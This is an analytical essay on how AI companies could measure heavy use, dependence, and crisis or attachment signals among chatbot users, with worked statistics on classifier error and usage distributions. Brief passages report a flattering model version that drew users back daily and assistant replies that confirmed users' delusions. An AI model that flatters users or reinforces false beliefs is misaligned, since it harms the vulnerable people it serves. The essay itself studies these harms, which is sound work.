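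The minutes are estimates. If the next message came within a minute, the researchers counted the time in between, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Under this rule, messages at 9:00:00, 9:00:40 and 9:04:00 add up to 70 seconds, while a company that ends a session after 30 minutes of silence would count four minutes. The trial's 28 minutes could easily be an hour under another company's rule. When Phang and colleagues checked their rule against the length of real audio conversations, it tended to undercount. They expected it to undercount typing in particular, which may explain part of the gap between text and voice.

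### The same intensity with different purposes

People use Character.AI to talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. More intense use was associated with higher well-being. But people who said companionship was their main reason for using it had lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among intense users.

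For people with other main purposes, well-being rose by 0.30 for each step up in intensity. For companionship users the slope was 0.31 lower, at −0.01, so their well-being hardly varied with intensity. The difference between the groups grew because well-being was higher among the more intense users in the first group. The coefficients don't show that companionship users feel worse the more they use the chatbots.

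The "intensity" score also measures more than time. The supplement to the 2026 journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, lists the seven questions behind the score. One asks for daily time, in six bands from under 10 minutes to more than three hours. Another asks how many chatbots the person feels comfortable confiding in. The other five ask whether the person agrees with statements, such as that they are proud to tell people they use the chatbots or would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Happy people may be more enthusiastic, which could explain the positive link between intensity and well-being. That link disappeared in the analysis that used the donated chats to measure companionship, while companionship was still associated with lower well-being.

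The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show what causes what. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company, and people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Still, if people who use chatbots equally intensively differ in well-being depending on what they use them for, counting hours without recording purpose will group them together.

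A company couldn't identify companionship use just by asking people for their main purpose. Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship, yet 51% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation.

### How often people come back

Among the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey, feeling dependent had a correlation of 0.53 with frequency of use, 0.35 with a rise in use over time, and 0.17 with session length. Milton and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who focus on long sessions should consider frequency too.

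The result is plausible, but 0.53 probably overstates the link between use and dependence. Respondents named constant, habitual use as a sign of dependence, so those who used a chatbot all day had a reason to call themselves dependent. They also reported both their dependence and their use from memory. People who worry about a habit may overestimate how often they do it, and that alone would produce a correlation.

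Logs avoid this problem. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and joined the answers to server logs for the previous four weeks. They counted a person's use as problematic if the person reported both a loss of control and serious harm to sleep, relationships, work or school, or life overall. Loss of control meant having little or no control over time on the site, or being very worried about missing posts. By this definition 3.1% of users had a problem, which Cheng and colleagues regard as an upper bound because many researchers use stricter criteria.

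The affected users spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than other users of the same age, gender, number of friends and length of membership. They had 13.5% more sessions, and a larger share of their sessions took place between midnight and four in the morning. They were also 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the past four weeks, perhaps to try to regain control. This difference is much larger than the difference in time spent, and an AI company could look for similar behavior, such as deleting the app and reinstalling it a few days later.

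Cheng and colleagues also measured frequency in a way AI companies could copy. They counted how many of the day's 24 one-hour slots contained at least one session, and the affected users were active in more slots. This count depends far less on how a company defines a session than a session count does. The man who asks an assistant forty times a day whether he locked the door would be active in about 16 slots, whether the company ends a session after five minutes or thirty.

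Time spent on Facebook was only loosely connected to reporting a problem with it. Women spent 16% more time on the site than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report a problem. Users who reported a problem also rated their time on the site as 9.1% more valuable than other users did. People who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report a problem, and the breakup might explain both the distress and the extra use.

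The night-time figure has the same weakness. In its notes on a later internal survey, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Facebook pointed out that some people may use Facebook because they can't sleep, rather than sleep badly because they use it. Facebook also acknowledged that the survey's deliberately broader definition of problematic use was bound to produce a higher percentage. The 3.1% therefore depends on the definition used, and a company could publish a much higher or lower figure without any change among its users.

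### Remembered time and logged time

People generally don't know their own habits well, which limits how much the surveys can be trusted. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital...*, pooled studies that had measured digital media use through both self-reports and device logs. An earlier version, *Measurement Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, drew on 104 results and found only a moderate correlation between the two. Parry and colleagues also report that questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less well.

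That last finding may mean that the questionnaires are poor, or that problematic use has little to do with the amount of use. Facebook's results at least partly support the second explanation, since even people who reported serious harm and a loss of control spent only about a fifth more time on the site. Either way, a survey that asks people both how long they use an assistant and whether they have a problem is weak evidence about time. AI companies already have exact usage times, so they need to ask users only about sleep, friendships and control.

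### What a published distribution is good for

A distribution of use would show how many heavy users there are and how much they use the assistant. When Phang and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users, so its top 1% was at least 4 million people and its top 0.1% at least 400,000. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those 400,000 spent two hours a day with ChatGPT or ten. Researchers could use this information to decide whom to survey. Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users, because effects on a small group may not show up in an average or a random sample of everyone.

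Publishing percentiles would also let readers compare products. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. That could mean that nearly everyone spends somewhat longer, or that a few people spend most of the day. The 50th and 99th percentiles for each product would show which, provided the companies measured minutes and counted inactive days in the same way.

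Usage percentiles may be most useful for tracking one product over time. In April 2025 OpenAI knew that users who got HH, a flattering version of its model, were more likely to return daily. If the 99th percentile had jumped from three hours to five while the median stayed the same, OpenAI would have had reason to find out what was happening to the heaviest users before releasing the model to everyone. Separate figures for each age group would be even more useful, since on Facebook people under 25 were almost twice as likely as others to report a problem. Percentiles can't show how individual users change, because the people in the top 1% may be different every month.

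These findings do not support a cut-off in hours between healthy and pathological reliance. In the ChatGPT trial, a cut-off of half an hour a day would have flagged nobody, not even the people whose dependence rose. A lower cut-off would flag many people who use an assistant for work.

The Facebook study allows a rough estimate of how badly a cut-off based on time would perform. Affected users spent more time than others by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's times are spread). The estimate assumes that time follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, although real usage is more lopsided. Out of 10,000 users, 310 would have a problem. A cut-off that catches the heaviest 5% of unaffected users would flag about 511 people, including 27 with a problem, and miss the other 283 affected users. A stricter cut-off, at the heaviest 1% of unaffected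 users, would flag about 103 people, six of them affected.

The gap may be wider for AI assistants than it was for Facebook. To find out, a company would have to match survey responses to its own logs, as Facebook did in 2018.

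## Escalation: change in the same users over time

Two snapshots of a company's heaviest 1% of users, taken a year apart, can look identical whether the same people kept up their use or nearly all of them cut back and others took their place. To tell these cases apart, the company has to follow a fixed group of users over time.

A service's average use can also rise when individual users barely change. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Messages per conversation rose by about half across the service. Individual users changed far less, and those active on 11 to 25 days came to send fewer. The growth came from newcomers, who wrote more from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson add that changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so their averages don't rule out a small group whose use climbed steeply.

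Departures can have the same effect. If one user sends 2 messages a day and another sends 10, the average is 6, and it rises to 10 when the first user quits. OpenAI's finding that users send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up may partly reflect this, if it includes only people who stayed.

### Counting the users whose use climbs

The escalation rate is the share of a fixed group of users whose use rises by a stated amount over a stated period and stays at that level. One workable version starts with everyone who used the assistant between January and March. A user counts as escalating if their weekly use from April to June is at least double what it was in the first three months and at least seven hours, and stays above both levels from July to September. The company then divides the number of escalating users by the size of the original group, including people who have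 stopped using the assistant.

The count would include someone who went from two minutes a week to four if there were no seven-hour minimum, and a student who relied on the assistant for a single thesis if there were no condition on the last three months. If the company left out people who had quit, the rate would go up whenever light users lost interest. The measure still misses people who already spent most of the day with the assistant in January, because they can't double their use.

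A table of how users move between levels of use includes them. The invented example below follows 10,000 users from one quarter to the next. Light use is under one hour a week, moderate use is one to seven hours, and heavy use is more than seven.

| First quarter | Light in the second | Moderate in the second | Heavy in the second | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light (8,000) | 7,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
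| Moderate (1,500) | 500 | 850 | 100 | 50 |
| Heavy (500) | 50 | 130 | 300 | 20 |
| Total (10,000) | 7,550 | 1,480 | 500 | 470 |

Both quarters have 500 heavy users, but only 300 people are heavy users in both. Of the 200 new heavy users in the second quarter, 100 went straight from light use to heavy. Separate snapshots of each quarter would miss this change. The levels have to be set in hours, because if "heavy" meant the top 5%, each person who entered the group would push someone else out, and the table could never show a general rise in use.

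The last column is hard to interpret because people stop for very different reasons. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts, describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year, then left altogether, grieving, after an update made the companion more distant. Usage logs would not distinguish this user from someone who had recovered.

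Heavy users of Character.AI tended to remain heavier users than others over about a year, but users' relative intensity changed considerably. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using the service. Users who initially scored one standard deviation above average on intensity were typically still above average at the second survey, but by less than half as much.

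Those who kept up intense use also reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people seemed to account for most of the difference. But the second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have kept people using the chatbots. Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey, and the rest may have fared better or worse. A company could fill in the usage table from its own logs without leaving out anyone who still had an account.

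### From a weekly rate to a yearly one

Persistence is the share of flagged users whom the classifier flags again after stated intervals, such as four and twelve weeks. Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one requires this figure. One such weekly rate is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

For simplicity, this example assumes that the same people use the service every week. If the classifier always flags the same ones, it flags 0.15% of users over the year. At the other extreme, every user has a 0.15% chance of being flagged each week, independent of other weeks. The chance of not being flagged all year is then 0.9985⁵², or about 92.5%, so the classifier would flag about 7.5% of users at least once. Among 100 million users, it would flag 150,000 people over the year in the first case and about 7.5 million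 in the second.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and persistence would show roughly where:

| Who the classifier flags | Flagged again after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | At least once in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same people all year | 100% | 100% | 0.15% |
| People in episodes of eight weeks on average | 59% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Half the same people, half a new random draw each week | 50% | 50% | 3.9% |
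| A new random draw each week | 0.15% | 0.15% | 7.5% |

The second row assumes that each week one in eight flagged users leaves the group and someone else takes their place. Its four-week figure is close to the third row's, but the twelve-week figures differ widely, and the yearly totals differ more than threefold. A company should therefore publish persistence at both four and twelve weeks.

OpenAI's weekly rate is consistent with every row of the table, but the rows describe different public health problems. If the same 150,000 people are in trouble all year, they need lasting help, perhaps treatment. If 7.5 million people each have one bad week, few would meet the ICD-11's requirement of a persistent pattern, and product changes would reach them better than treatment.

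Classifier errors also distort persistence. Suppose the same people are affected all year, but the classifier misses each of them in half the weeks, at random. Only 50% of those it flags in one week would be flagged four weeks later, so a lasting problem would look partly temporary. Random false alarms also look like brief episodes. The company would have to publish error rates alongside persistence. It would also have to report flagged users who have since left as a separate group.

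Collections of donated chats can't replace these figures. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should act on recurring patterns of behavior rather than single signals, but among the donors to their study whose files had usable time stamps, the median chat history spanned only about two and a half hours.

### Signs of lost control

Rising use does not show whether a person could stop. Some actions that a company can log come closer, because the user has tried to cut down or has had a prompt to do so:

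- Overridden limits: of the users who set themselves a daily limit, the share who go past it on at least half of the days in a month.
- Dismissed break reminders: of the users who see a reminder to take a break, the share who are usually still writing 30 minutes later.
- Return after deletion: of the users who delete their account, the share who open one again within 30 days.
- Repeated attempts: the share of all users who set a limit or delete their account at least three times in six months, and each time return to their earlier level of use within four weeks.

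Overridden limits are better evidence than dismissed reminders, because people who set a limit have said how much use they want. The company chooses to send reminders, and a programmer with a deadline will dismiss one just to keep working. But the share of people who override their limits can mislead unless the company also reports how many people set them. If the setting is hard to find, only the most worried users may find it, and the share could be high even though few people override a limit.

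The Facebook study gives some support for deletion as a measure, because temporary deactivation was far more common among users who reported a problem. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a 2025 study, similarly describes posts by teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI and felt empty or anxious without it. Forum posts can't show how common this is, since people who quit easily have little reason to write about it.

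Someone may also return to an assistant only because they tried a competitor's product and didn't like it. A company could find out by asking returning users why they left. Leaving and returning repeatedly is less likely to have an innocent explanation, but it will be rarer, and the company can count it only if it can still recognize returning users.

### When the assistant disappears

An outage takes the assistant away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted a break, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare users' behavior before and after.

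The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied outages of Character.AI through a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage on 10 June it received more than 30 times as many. Many posts during outages described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and restlessness, or described losing sleep and neglecting responsibilities.

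The surge is weak evidence of dependence, because when any popular service fails, people go online to ask whether it is down for others. Even at thirty times the normal rate, there were only about 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. The descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence, but AISI does not report what share of posts contained them.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion, and analyzes Reddit posts around 19 of them, from 90 days before to 14 days after. To account for changes in general mood, it also tracks forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After a typical disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10% and stress by 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 11.5%, but the uncertainty range included no rise. The increase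 in suicidal expression was larger when the company had removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular character or romantic conversation.

These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary product change. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or it had provoked a documented negative reaction. The share of distressed posts can also rise because upset people post more often, even if no more people are upset.

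Users can protest the loss of a model for different reasons. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found warm, from most users, then restored it within days after an outcry. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described how much the writer's work depended on it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a far larger collection of posts and classed about a fifth as concerned with the campaign itself or with users' rights. A user can object to losing a product they pay for without being dependent on it.

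Asking about grief and annoyance separately is one way to tell them apart. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 paper, describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika imagined losing things they were fond of. They expected about as much disappointment over the companion as over a favorite app, brand or car, but more mourning. Only the loss of a pet ranked higher. These were predictions, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

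OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If only paying customers could select it, the share of paying customers who did so was higher. The figure also shows that OpenAI could identify these users. It could compare them with equally heavy users of other models in the months before and after the retirement, and report how many in each group left, cut back or began to show signs of crisis. Any change confined to GPT-4o's users would probably be due to losing the model, and the company would not have to judge the effect from only those who chose to complain in public.

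### Wanting more and liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two normally go together, but in addiction the wanting can persist or grow while the pleasure fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI.

Researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, as a measure of liking. Once a week, they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, as a measure of wanting.

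At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting grew in all groups, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month did not measurably improve participants' mental health or social lives.

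For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign that dependency is forming. But a quarter of participants would show this pattern by chance if each trend independently had an even chance of rising or falling. The comparison between the randomly assigned chatbot versions is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

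The trial fixed how long people talked, so it can't show whether such a chatbot leads people to use it more over time, but it suggests comparing how much they want to use it with how much they enjoy it. Logs of how often people come back give a rough measure of wanting, but not of enjoyment. A company could ask a random sample of users to rate their conversations every month, then report the share whose use is rising while their ratings fall. A programmer who uses the assistant more because the model has improved should not show this pattern.

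Interpreting a trend requires a comparison group, even in a trial. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants in every condition felt closer to the chatbot as the sessions went on. Without the other conditions, readers could easily have attributed the change to personalization.

### Other reasons for rising use

Use can climb because the product has improved. Companies often release a new model or feature to some users before others. If they choose the early users at random, the difference in escalation rates between the two groups is the effect of the release. To learn whether the extra use does harm, the company would also have to ask both groups about sleep, mood and time with friends.

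A new job is harder to rule out as the cause of increased use. If the job is the cause, the extra use should fall mostly in working hours and consist of work, which a classifier can label. Researchers can compare the user with other people whose work use has risen by the same amount. If the user's private conversations at night have grown much more than theirs, the job is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers could also ask about the job in a survey.

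Illness that began before use increased, such as depression, is the most difficult case. A survey that starts before the increase can compare equally depressed people whose use later rose with those whose use did not. The two groups may still differ in other ways, but an experiment that changes people's use at random avoids this problem.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. They blocked 36 services in participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended. Because assignment was random, earlier illness can't easily explain the result, although more people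 dropped out of the one-day group.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, but the benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they had been using AI. This is another reason to follow users over time, though both measures were self-reported.

The trial probably left out many of the people with the most serious problems, because it admitted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Even so, of the 263 people in the fourteen-day group who completed the final survey, 49 broke the ban and lost an $80 bonus. Some may have needed an assistant for work, and others may have been unable to stay away, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many broke the ban for each reason.

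## Rates of conversations that signal crisis or attachment

Time stamps show that someone wrote to an assistant at three in the morning, but not whether they were finishing an essay or thinking about suicide. A classifier can look in the text for signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis or mania, and the conversations it flags are crisis-signal conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates for signs of crisis and looked for signs of attachment.

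### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of signs were on ChatGPT in a given week:

| Sign | Share of users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

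The groups can overlap, because one person can show both suicidal intent and unusual attachment. The three user rates add up to 0.37%, but the share of users with at least one sign could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

Even small percentages of ChatGPT's users are a lot of people. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users was 560,000 people, and on the same basis 0.15% was 1.2 million. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the 0.15% rate has stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, published in September 2026, still used the October 2025 data for its estimate of more than a million users.

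More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, rating the model's actual replies and advising on the approach. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating replies, but that rate doesn't measure how accurately the classifiers find people in crisis.

### Anthropic's estimates

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1,499,397 Claude conversations, a random sample from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%, and a larger model rated those on seven scales from "none" to "severe". Four of the scales, including dependence, attachment and vulnerability, described the user. The other three described how the exchange might affect the user, such as by distorting their beliefs about reality or leading them to hand over personal decisions.

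The larger model classified 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential for reality distortion. It classified about one in 300 as showing severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a threat to the user's safety. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

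Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, but they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude did something wrong, such as confirming a delusion or making up information. If a user describes a delusion and the assistant gently disagrees, the user may count towards OpenAI's rate, but the conversation should not count towards Anthropic's.

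Sharma and colleagues also analyzed about 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence. If those were all the cases in the sample, the rate was about 0.26%. In roughly a quarter of these conversations, the user had no other support or had rejected it. Most of the users had some human support but felt it left gaps.

The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of use. If a service had a rate of 0.5% for programming and 4% for everything else, growth in programming from 40% to 60% of conversations would lower the overall rate from 2.6% to 1.9%, even though the service would be no safer for anyone. Separate rates for each topic would keep readers from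 mistaking a change in topics for an improvement in safety.

Users tended to like the riskier conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and in those where the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average only where users had acted or made judgments in ways they often seemed to regret. People choose which conversations to rate, so the pattern may not hold for all of Claude's users. But a person who has been convinced by an assistant that the neighbors are spying on them may well be grateful for the help, and a company that looked only for falling satisfaction would miss them.

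Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so they also provide one of the few trends over time. From late 2024 to late 2025, the rates of potential distortion and of vulnerability rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Both also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more comfortable disclosing their problems. Or people may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so that personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. Using the same classifier throughout was therefore not enough to make the months comparable.

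### How much use is emotional

Few personal conversations with assistants show signs of crisis. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and classified 2.9% as emotional, meaning that people sought relationship advice, coaching, counseling, company, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all the conversations.

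The low share does not show that few people rely on Claude emotionally. Anthropic did not analyze individual users or extreme patterns of use, and it acknowledged that this made emotional dependency hard to study. The appendix to that study (Anthropic, 2025) reports that no type of emotional conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, and Anthropic concludes that a few heavy users were not driving the results. But a random sample of conversations includes only some of each person's conversations. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 50, users in the sample who each had 15 emotional conversations in those two weeks would also have averaged about 1.15. To interpret the figure, readers would need to know what fraction of all conversations Anthropic sampled.

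OpenAI's data look similar. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations from the period up to July 2025. According to a summary by the United Nations University, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play.

Newer figures are higher. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026. The leaked OpenAI document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's 6% includes questions about careers, health, money and law, such as whether to refinance a mortgage. Its 2025 study would not have counted many such questions as emotional, so the newer figures do not show that emotional use has risen several times over.

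OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October 2026. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gives figures from it on average time, long sessions, break reminders and schoolwork, but none on crisis or attachment. Average time is no substitute for those figures, because a teenager can disclose a suicidal plan in two minutes.

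### Users, conversations and messages

Two services with the same number of people in crisis can publish very different rates. In this invented example, each service has 10,000 weekly users, and 15 of them are in crisis:

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations in the week | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations that mention a crisis | 15 | 300 |
| Share of users | 0.15% | 0.15% |
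| Share of conversations | 0.05% | 0.30% |

Each person in crisis mentions it in one conversation a week on service A and in 20 on service B. The share of conversations that mention a crisis is six times as high on service B, although no more people are in crisis. Returning 20 times a week is a warning sign, but readers could not tell from the share alone whether more people were in crisis or each person was returning more often.

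Readers can't convert a share of conversations into a share of users without knowing how those conversations are spread across users. Anthropic found severe vulnerability in one conversation in 300. Suppose its users average five conversations a week. If each vulnerable user had one conversation showing severe vulnerability that week, one user in 60 was severely vulnerable, but if each had ten, it was one in 600.

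Dividing OpenAI's message rates by its user rates doesn't reliably show how many flagged messages each flagged user sends. For psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages divided by 0.07% of users gives one-seventh, which in principle means that a flagged user sends one-seventh as many flagged messages as an average user sends messages of any kind. If an average user sends 21 messages a week, that is three flagged messages. But the announcement doesn't include the average number of messages, and rounding makes the ratio very uncertain. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true ratio could be as low as one-fifteenth or nearly as high as one-quarter. For suicide, the division is meaningless because only the message rate includes implicit signs.

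Disclosures sometimes leave unclear what a percentage is a share of. Anthropic introduced its figure as 6% of 1 million conversations seeking guidance from Claude, but calculated it from the about 639,000 that remained after filtering for unique users. Its classifier found 37,657 conversations that sought guidance, which is 5.9% of the filtered sample and 3.8% of the original million. The 6% is also not the share of users who ever ask Claude for guidance, because the sample may include a different conversation from someone who has asked for it.

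A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing the actual counts of flagged and total users, conversations and messages for the same week, using the same definition.

### Correcting for classifier errors

When a condition is rare, a classifier that almost never makes a mistake can still produce a badly wrong rate. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis, or 150 out of every 100,000. A classifier that catches 80% of them flags 120. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,850 users, that adds about 100 people, and the company publishes a rate of 0.22%. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of them, that adds about 200, and the published rate is 0.32%.

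The share of real cases that a classifier catches is its sensitivity, and the share of other users that it correctly passes is its specificity. Anyone who knows both can recover the true rate, with all the quantities written as decimals:

true rate = (published rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the classifier with 99.9% specificity, the corrected rate is (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.15%. A company therefore has to publish its classifier's sensitivity and specificity along with the rate. OpenAI published neither and did not say whether it had already corrected its estimates.

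If it had not, and if its classifier catches 80% of cases, the 0.15% it reported for suicidal planning or intent could correspond to very different true rates:

| Specificity | True rate behind a published 0.15% |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.19% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |
| 99.85% | 0% |

In the last row, every flagged user is a false alarm. There is no reason to think this is the case, but readers can't rule it out from the published figures.

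OpenAI describes its errors in terms of precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, another name for sensitivity. Those two numbers would also be enough to find the true rate, which equals the published rate times precision divided by recall. Precision is easy to measure, since clinicians only have to review a few hundred flagged cases. It would be about 55% in the example with 99.9% specificity. Recall is much harder to measure. If the classifier misses 20% of cases at a true rate of 0.15%, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 unflagged users to find three missed cases. They could reduce that work by checking more of the users whom the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results.

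False alarms also hide real change. With 99.8% specificity, if the share of users in crisis doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the published rate would rise by only a little over a third, from 0.32% to 0.44%. A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% would raise the published rate by almost half even if the share of users in crisis stayed the same. OpenAI's warning that its later measurements may not be comparable is therefore important.

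Heavy users are especially likely to set off false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, and a user is flagged if any of their messages is. Someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm each week, while a programmer who sends 500 has a nearly 5% chance. If a company found more signs of crisis among its heaviest users, the difference might mostly reflect how many messages they send. The company would have to measure the classifier's specificity separately for light and heavy users.

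Anthropic published much more about its models' errors than OpenAI did, but not enough to correct the rates it reported. Sharma and colleagues tested their first, smaller model on 5,000 conversations and found that it discarded about 12% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any scale. Missing 12% of cases would only lower a rate of 0.086% to 0.076%, but false alarms could change the rate far more. If the larger model wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe for reality distortion, that would be about 1,100 conversations, nearly as many as the 1,140 it rated severe in total.

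The validation was too small to detect such an error rate. One person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time. Even if the model had made no false "severe" ratings in those 50 conversations, the real rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. The test conversations were also drawn from rated conversations, with extra cases that looked severe, so they were not typical of ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues caution that their rates are not precise.

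An agreement figure combines false positives and missed cases, so it can't replace sensitivity and specificity. In Anthropic's 2025 study, human raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. If Claude had wrongly labeled 15.7% of ordinary conversations as emotional, the reported rate of emotional conversations would have been more than 15%, instead of 2.9%.

### Comparison with the general population

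Even an accurate rate of suicidal signs would need a baseline, because some people in any large group are suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 5% of American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2023 and about 1.4% made a plan. OpenAI's 0.15% is much lower, but it covers one week rather than a year.

Converting between the weekly and annual rates requires knowing how long people's plans last. If each person's planning lasted one week, the average weekly rate would be 1.4% divided by 52, or about 0.03%. If it lasted all year, the weekly rate would be 1.4%. OpenAI's rate would match the annual rate if planning lasted between five and six weeks on average and everyone told ChatGPT about it. If only one in five told ChatGPT, planning would have to last about 28 weeks. The comparison therefore can't show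 whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

The groups also differ, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and some are teenagers. The survey relied on self-reports, while a classifier may mistake a user who is writing a novel or worried about a friend for one in crisis. OpenAI could make a much better comparison by asking a random sample of its users the survey's questions and adjusting for age and country.

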